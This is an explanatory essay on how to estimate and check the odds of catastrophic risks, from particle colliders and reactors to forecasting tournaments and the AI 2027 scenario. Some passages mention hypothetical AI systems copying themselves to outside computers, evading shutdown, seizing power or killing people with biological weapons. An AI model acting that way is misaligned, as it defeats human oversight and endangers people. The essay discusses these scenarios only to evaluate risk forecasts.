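The same question came up again when physicists built machines that smash particles together at very high energies. Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva feared that a collision could produce a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They also feared that a collision could create a black hole, or make empty space collapse to a lower energy state, and that this collapse would spread at the speed of light.

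The main reassurance is that the Moon and other bodies have survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays, which are particles from space, often at higher energies than any machine can reach. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the Moon harmlessly, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. An influential analysis for the RHIC therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down and end up inside new stars, which would then explode. The analysis used the rate at which stars explode to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

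That argument has about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say this would easily overshadow the calculated risk, though that also depends on how likely disaster is if the argument contains an error. If that probability is above about 1 in 1.5 million, the possibility of error contributes more than 2 in a billion to the total risk.

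After the RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a possible flaw in the argument, which had ignored the effect later called the anthropic shadow. They corrected for this and got a bound of one in a trillion a year, lower than the original. Ord and colleagues count the omission as a serious gap that the experts had missed, but anyone who rejects the anthropic shadow, as Thomas does, could deny that the original argument needed correcting.

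They also calculated how low the risk would have to be to justify running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a total risk of disaster of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. The limit was only an illustration, but they could find no plausible set of numbers that would justify running the LHC without a substantial argument to support those numbers.

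*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC's black-hole analysis, cited a probability below 10^−40 at a conference. That number can only be the first term of the formula. The chance that physicists have misunderstood black holes is small, but nobody could show that it is anywhere near as small as 10^−40.

### When the last term is tiny

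Defenders of a safety study can reply that the chance of disaster given a flaw may also be tiny. The formula doesn't require it to be 1 in 1,000. If it is one in a billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error leaves the total at one in a billion. Most flaws in safety arguments are harmless, and Tegmark and Bostrom's correction made the collider look safer. But defenders must support their reply with a separate argument, and there are several ways to make one.

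An analyst can ask what else would have to be true for the disaster to happen. For strangelets, the exotic matter must be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider must produce a negatively charged clump of it, and the clump must react with normal matter often enough to grow. If each condition has a 1 in 100 chance given the ones before it, the danger is one in a million even without the cosmic-ray argument. That figure could be too low if the analyst overlooks a common cause.

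A second argument that doesn't rely on the first also helps. The LHC's black-hole analysis has three. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped those made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that undermines every argument, the chance that they all fail is at least that high, however many arguments physicists add.

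For some actions the risks on the two sides cancel. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no more reason to fear dropping it than to fear holding on to it. This is how Ord and colleagues answer the charge that their reasoning would forbid everything. (A related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could control a decision by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.)

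These arguments are fairly strong for colliders, because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. They are weaker for AI, because nothing comparable has happened in nature and people have described plausible ways it could cause a disaster. Someone who calculates a one-in-a-million risk from AI would therefore struggle to show that the risk is still tiny if the calculation is wrong.

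### Calculated risks and outcomes

For a few technologies, enough time has passed to compare calculated risks with what happened. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about one melt. Five major ones have occurred: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, five times the calculated rate.

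If the study's rate had applied everywhere, the chance of five or more meltdowns would have been about 0.4%. But the three at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami knocked out the power to their cooling systems. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, and the chance of three or more at the study's rate is about 8%. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design that the study did not examine. American reactors have had one major meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's rate gives a 22% chance of at least one in that time. The worldwide record therefore suggests that 1 in 20,000 was too low as a general rate, but the American record is consistent with it.

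After the 1986 *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated it, asked people at NASA how likely a Space Shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, and managers gave 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expect to lose only one. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 Shuttle missions and lost two vehicles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights.

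| Assumed chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | About 1 in a million |

Feynman collected these figures after *Challenger* was lost, so the first loss did not test a forecast. Still, the managers' figure is impossible to reconcile with the record, and applying the formula would have given a reason not to rely on it. Someone who was 90% sure that the managers were right, and otherwise trusted the engineers, would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* also lacked large statistical trials, and argues that the difference between their evidence and the evidence about AI is one of degree.

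People remember the Shuttle and Fukushima because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often calculated risks are too low. A fair test would include technologies that turned out safer than their designers expected. A very low figure is also much easier to refute than to confirm. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. If a reactor model gives the wrong frequency of pump failures, it is unlikely to predict meltdowns well, though a model that predicts pump failures correctly could still leave out tsunamis.

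### Percentages and "1 in X"

When nobody can calculate a risk, researchers ask people for their estimates, and the answers can depend heavily on the form of the question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament. Alongside it, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who came largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

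| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The second survey asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of percentages, and it also showed people examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The examples may have pulled the answers down, because a number people have just seen can influence their next estimate. Or percentages may have pushed the first answers up, since many people rarely use a percentage below 1. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group the percentage format with the rare events, and another group the "1 in X" format with common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

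*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". Someone expressing the same degree of worry might therefore choose a lower probability in the "1 in X" format than as a percentage, but is very unlikely to choose one 600,000 times lower. Some readers also think a larger X means a larger risk, so a worried person could enter a huge number by mistake.

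Neither set of answers is easy to believe. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* also found a median of 5% for extinction this century among Americans, so the percentage answer is repeatable, but that doesn't make it accurate. The "1 in X" answer is probably too low. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the graduates' figure for all causes together. The relative answers changed much less than the absolute ones. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have had a rough idea of how the risk from AI compares with other risks, but almost no idea how large any of these risks is.

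Experts may be less sensitive to the format, since those in the tournament mostly had views on these risks already and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. But the published comparison covers only the public, and a much smaller effect would still matter. AI experts in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would reduce that to 0.005%. In *80,000 Hours' Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

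A comment titled *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking people first to choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The interviewer can also show them what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction from any disease at 1% and from a natural pandemic at 0.8% is attributing only a fifth of the risk to engineered diseases, and may want to change one of the numbers.

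Some tournament forecasters gave a risk of exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that most of them were superforecasters and suggests that they meant "astronomically low". Taken literally, zero leaves no room for a mistake in the forecaster's reasoning.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. At least one side in six has a star, and at most four in six do. Lohn calls these two numbers the belief and the plausibility. Someone who goes by the visible sides would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence both for and against it, or almost no evidence either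 way. The two cases call for different research, but a person who has to accept or refuse a bet on the star still needs one number.

Another approach is to give each step of a staged estimate a range and calculate the resulting range for the overall probability. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and the analyst thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, depending on facts nobody knows yet. The average for each step is 50%, and the product of the averages is 6.25%. If the unknown facts are independent, the overall probability has five possible values.

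| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 in 16 | 65.6% |
| Three | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| Two | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| One | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| None | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

The median is 0.81%, about an eighth of the mean. One low probability is enough to make the product small, and high probabilities at other steps can't offset it because multiplying by a probability never increases the product. The mean is still 6.25%, since the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. Two-thirds of that mean comes from the one case in 16 where every step has a high probability.

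*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Bates, applied this reasoning to Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions were based on Carlsmith's premises and assumed that someone builds human-level AI. Multiplying a typical answer to each question gave 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each question, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, but around 5% were above 50%. The geometric mean of the odds was equivalent to a probability of 1.6%, which Bates presented as the community's best guess.

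Critics objected that 1.6% isn't the probability anyone should bet on. If a coin is equally likely to have a 1% or a 99% chance of landing heads, the probability of heads is the ordinary average, 50%. In Bates's simulation, 7.6% of the products were above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulated products was 9.65%, close to the 9.74% produced by multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers, as expected for independent quantities. The fall from 18.7% to under 10% therefore came from using a different kind of average, not from uncertainty about the steps.

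The assumption of independence is doubtful too. If one forecaster gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%, their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random, as in the simulation, gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the simulated forecasters give 10% for some steps and 99% for others. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the average was about 17%. A few extreme answers also had a large effect. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

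The spread is still useful if someone can find out which case is real. In the four-step example, a government that must decide today would estimate the risk at 6.25%. If it first learned the true probability of one particular step, its estimate would fall to 1.25% if that probability were 10%, or rise to 11.25% if it were 90%. Bates found that answers about whether people could contain a hostile AI did much to distinguish low-risk cases from high-risk ones, so that question is a good candidate for research. But disagreement among survey respondents is only a rough guide to how much uncertainty research could resolve.

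Ranges also leave out the chance that the tree itself is wrong, however wide the range on each step. In all 5,000 simulations, catastrophe required every listed step. If the tree gives an average risk of 10%, but there is a one-in-five chance that it omits a major route and the risk is then 30%, the overall risk is 14%.

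## Checking estimates against the forecasting record

Someone has to supply the numbers in a scenario tree, so it helps to know how well such people have forecast in the past. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and others in existential risk generally.

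### The 2022 tournament

Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged the teams, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

For dates after 2030, the organisers could not wait for the outcomes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued for measures of this kind in *Improving judgments of existential risk* because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. The method also addresses a worry raised in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. But people can score well by predicting the views of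 others who are wrong.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Different views about whether advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a later survey that asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply exists by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

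The experts were not a random sample of people who know about AI. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. In the 2025 journal version of the results, Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory requires. They think people looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a result soon. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried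 others were about the long run.

The overestimates are good evidence that the worried participants misjudged their peers. The contrast between short and long forecasts is weaker evidence, since someone who expected dangerous AI in the 2040s had no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant also gave more ordinary explanations, recalling that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames.

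People who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction. Nobody has shown that people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also more accurate about the distant future, so this pattern is not yet a reason to favour the low estimates. Superforecasters scored higher mainly because they predicted one another's answers well, and they are a small group who have discussed forecasts together for years.

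### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Well-educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

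| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI, where both groups had underestimated progress, and more wrong about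 climate technology.

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who initially thought each group equally likely to understand AI progress should, on that result alone, now put about 79% on the experts. The other three results add less evidence than they appear to, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four.

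The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI seems to explain only part of their disagreement with the experts about extinction. Their own answers suggest that if they became certain that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction would be about 1%, a third of the experts' original 3%. Across all the participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The record therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

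### Does short-range skill carry over?

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and the formulas do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the formula that extends the trend.

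It is hard to judge a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe from their record, because someone who always expects the world to stay much as it is will have an excellent record until something enormous happens. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 0.1% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. If none of the events happens, that outcome is only about 2.5 times as likely under the first forecaster's estimates as under the second's, so it takes a great many uneventful years to tell the two forecasters apart.

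A forecast of a global catastrophe can be checked against only one event, instead of 100. The tournament's superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 0.73% chance, and its AI experts gave it 5%. If none happens by 2050, that outcome will have been about 1.04 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts', which is almost no evidence that the superforecasters' estimate was better.

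Some habits of good short-range forecasters, such as starting from a base rate and keeping probabilities consistent, should also help with long-range questions, but how much is unknown. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will be better evidence about AI progress than about danger, so researchers have also looked for earlier events that bear on the danger itself.

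### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of existential catastrophe because it excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control.

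The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes were not all due to argument. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Participants searched for cruxes, questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

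Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained in his interview with 80,000 Hours why so alarming a discovery would matter so little to the sceptics. They gave it about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Since today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is, finding that no model can do these things would lower theirs only to about 0.09%. They were 99% sure of getting that answer, so they expected to learn almost nothing.

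The two groups also wanted different evidence. The success or failure of research on controlling AI would have done most to change the worried participants' minds, though a war between major powers would also have had an effect. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power, and theoretical arguments did little to persuade them.

Much of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave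 30%. The set included AI causing extinction, halving the population or making people miserable, so it was broader than the outcome for 2100. Still, many sceptics thought AI was dangerous but expected the danger much later.

The two groups reached their dates from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several steps. No single event before 2030 is likely to settle this disagreement.

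### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters. Between May and June 2026, it asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. It asked some questions on the assumption that progress is slow and AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and others on the assumption that progress is rapid and AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

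In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts similar questions to four leading AI models, initially GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and takes the median answer. AIRO also sets the threshold for catastrophe at a tenth of humanity, and counts catastrophes in which AI was the proximate cause.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
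|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 is less than half that of the tournament's experts, although AI advanced faster between the two surveys than most forecasters expected. The difference may come from who answered rather than from experts becoming less worried, because the tournament recruited partly from organisations that work on existential risk, while LEAP draws on a wider group.

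LEAP's overall 5% for 2100 lies between the figures for slow and rapid progress, as it should. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5% would imply about a 38% chance of rapid progress. This is rough, since progress could also fall in between and medians don't have to average exactly. For a reader who thinks rapid progress is now nearly certain, the panel's figures imply an estimate nearer 10%.

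Superforecasters in the same survey thought smaller AI disasters were likely. Their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Some panellists expected such events to frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The panel, like the tournament, may be underestimating the speed of AI progress. METR measures the longest software task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected this length, at an 80% success rate, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a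 model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

The reason to take AIRO seriously is that an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. But a test can only score forecasts on questions whose outcomes are known, so a good result leaves the same doubt about rare events as a superforecaster's record does. The models have also learned from human writing, including arguments and forecasts about AI risk, so their agreement with some human experts is not independent confirmation. The models' estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

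### *AI 2027* as a forecast

An estimate for 2100 is hard to check before then, but a story that dates its events can be checked as each date passes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they become superintelligent. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal is predictive accuracy, whereas Kahn defended his scenarios of nuclear war by denying that they were predictions.

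AI 2027 is a scenario that was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded and written again the same way. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. A "slowdown" ending, starting from roughly the same premises, was written afterward to show a more hopeful outcome.

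In February 2026 the AI Futures Project checked the first year of its AI 2027 scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. The scenario gave that company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real lead was about zero to two months. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, though the project admits that some were easy because they were already true at publication.

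The grade depends on how one calculates it. Averaging by category gives 65%, and averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The project prefers to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress ran at 104% of the pace in one version of the underlying model but only 66% of the pace on the project's published graph, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 had only the graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the published forecast.

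The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made another small shift in the same direction in August.

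The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They all now expected AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

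Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But less than three months earlier, such a large speed-up had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the model. A reader who was 90% confident in the model, and who thought the speed-up had a 40% chance if the model was wrong, should now be no more than about 47% confident in it. The new date could easily move again, because it rests partly on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

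FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the original *AI 2027* timeline, forecast that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, objects that *AI 2027* and its sequel treat superintelligence as inevitable. They describe futures with superintelligence at length and in lurid detail, but give a few short paragraphs to one in which nobody builds it. Wennerberg doesn't try to judge whether the predictions are true. But if people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can picture it, giving the dull futures so little space will make them seem less likely than they are.

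The grades so far cover only the early chapters, on subjects such as revenue, test scores and the speed of research. They don't show whether a superintelligent AI would want to kill people, or whether it could. The ending needs separate arguments, though someone who has watched the early chapters come roughly true may find it more believable.

### Branch points that events can settle

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find early events that would change the estimated probability of a final outcome. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. A conditional tree links these events and shows how much each one raises or lowers the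 probability of the final outcome. From the interviews, the researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions whose answers could be checked against events.

To choose between questions, a forecaster needs a measure of how much each answer would teach them. If U is the final outcome and C is the earlier event, a simple measure is the average size of the change in belief:

P(C) × |P(U given C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U given not C) − P(U)|.

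Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 5%. One event has a 20% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 15% if it happened and lower it to 2.5% if it didn't. The average size of the change is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5, or 4 percentage points. Another event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so its average change is about 0.09 points. The forecaster should watch for the first event, even though the second would change the estimate more if it happened.

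McCaslin and colleagues used a related measure, a percentage of the maximum information any question could provide. They had eight superforecasters rate their questions and the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, McCaslin and colleagues' were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Their best question overall was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective, and it scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. Eight people is a very small sample, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. Nobody yet knows whether the forecasters will change their minds as much as they predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the questions, along with the chance of extinction given each answer.

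Turning "AI takes power away from people" into such a question required a list of events with thresholds, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. One was that AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Another was that they prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The thresholds are arbitrary, but people who otherwise disagree could agree on whether a country had crossed them.

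Writers should also test a question's wording beforehand by inventing a few borderline events and deciding whether each should count. This can reveal some cases where the wording doesn't match what people want to know. For example, LEAP asked whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because the company had already released them, though anyone who cared about whether governments would intervene would probably have wanted it to.

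The question should also specify who will measure the outcome and what the current figure is. *AI 2027* predicted how much AI would speed up research, but the forecasters later lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start. By the end of 2025, their estimate had risen to about the original starting figure, so comparing the two would show no progress even though there had been some. A forecast also needs a probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, summarises a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". As worded there, no event could prove the prediction wrong, because a takeover that doesn't happen may still have been possible.

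Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments adopt triggers that would force a review of plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to give separate estimates for different policies.

A good branch point can help bystanders as well as the people who disagree. Suppose the event is a report from a named testing body, by the end of 2028, that an AI model has copied itself to outside computers and kept running for a week despite attempts to stop it. The two forecasters below have overall estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

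| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 30% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 30% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 15.7% | 0.08% |

A bystander who trusts them equally starts at about 10%. If the event happens, it was 15 times as likely on the worried forecaster's view, so the bystander should give that view 15 times the weight of the sceptic's and move to about 28%. If it doesn't happen, the bystander should give the sceptic slightly more weight and move to about 6.6%. This assumes that whoever was right about the event is also more likely to be right about what follows it. The tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and views of long-range risk, so a cautious bystander would move only part of the way towards these figures.

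## Dismissing an argument for doom or giving it too much weight

People sometimes find no mistake in an argument for catastrophe and still can't believe its conclusion. They can't yet use forecasters' track records to judge whether the conclusion is right. They may dismiss the argument too easily or give it too much weight, and intelligent people defend each response.

### Radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen made a case for setting arguments for doom aside in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would bring. Printing helped start the scientific revolution and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He answers predictions of doom with "radical agnosticism",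 the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He adds that people become gloomier the longer they argue about the future, because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a world would keep working.

Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, replied in his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could say what would happen, but that uncertainty would not be reassuring.

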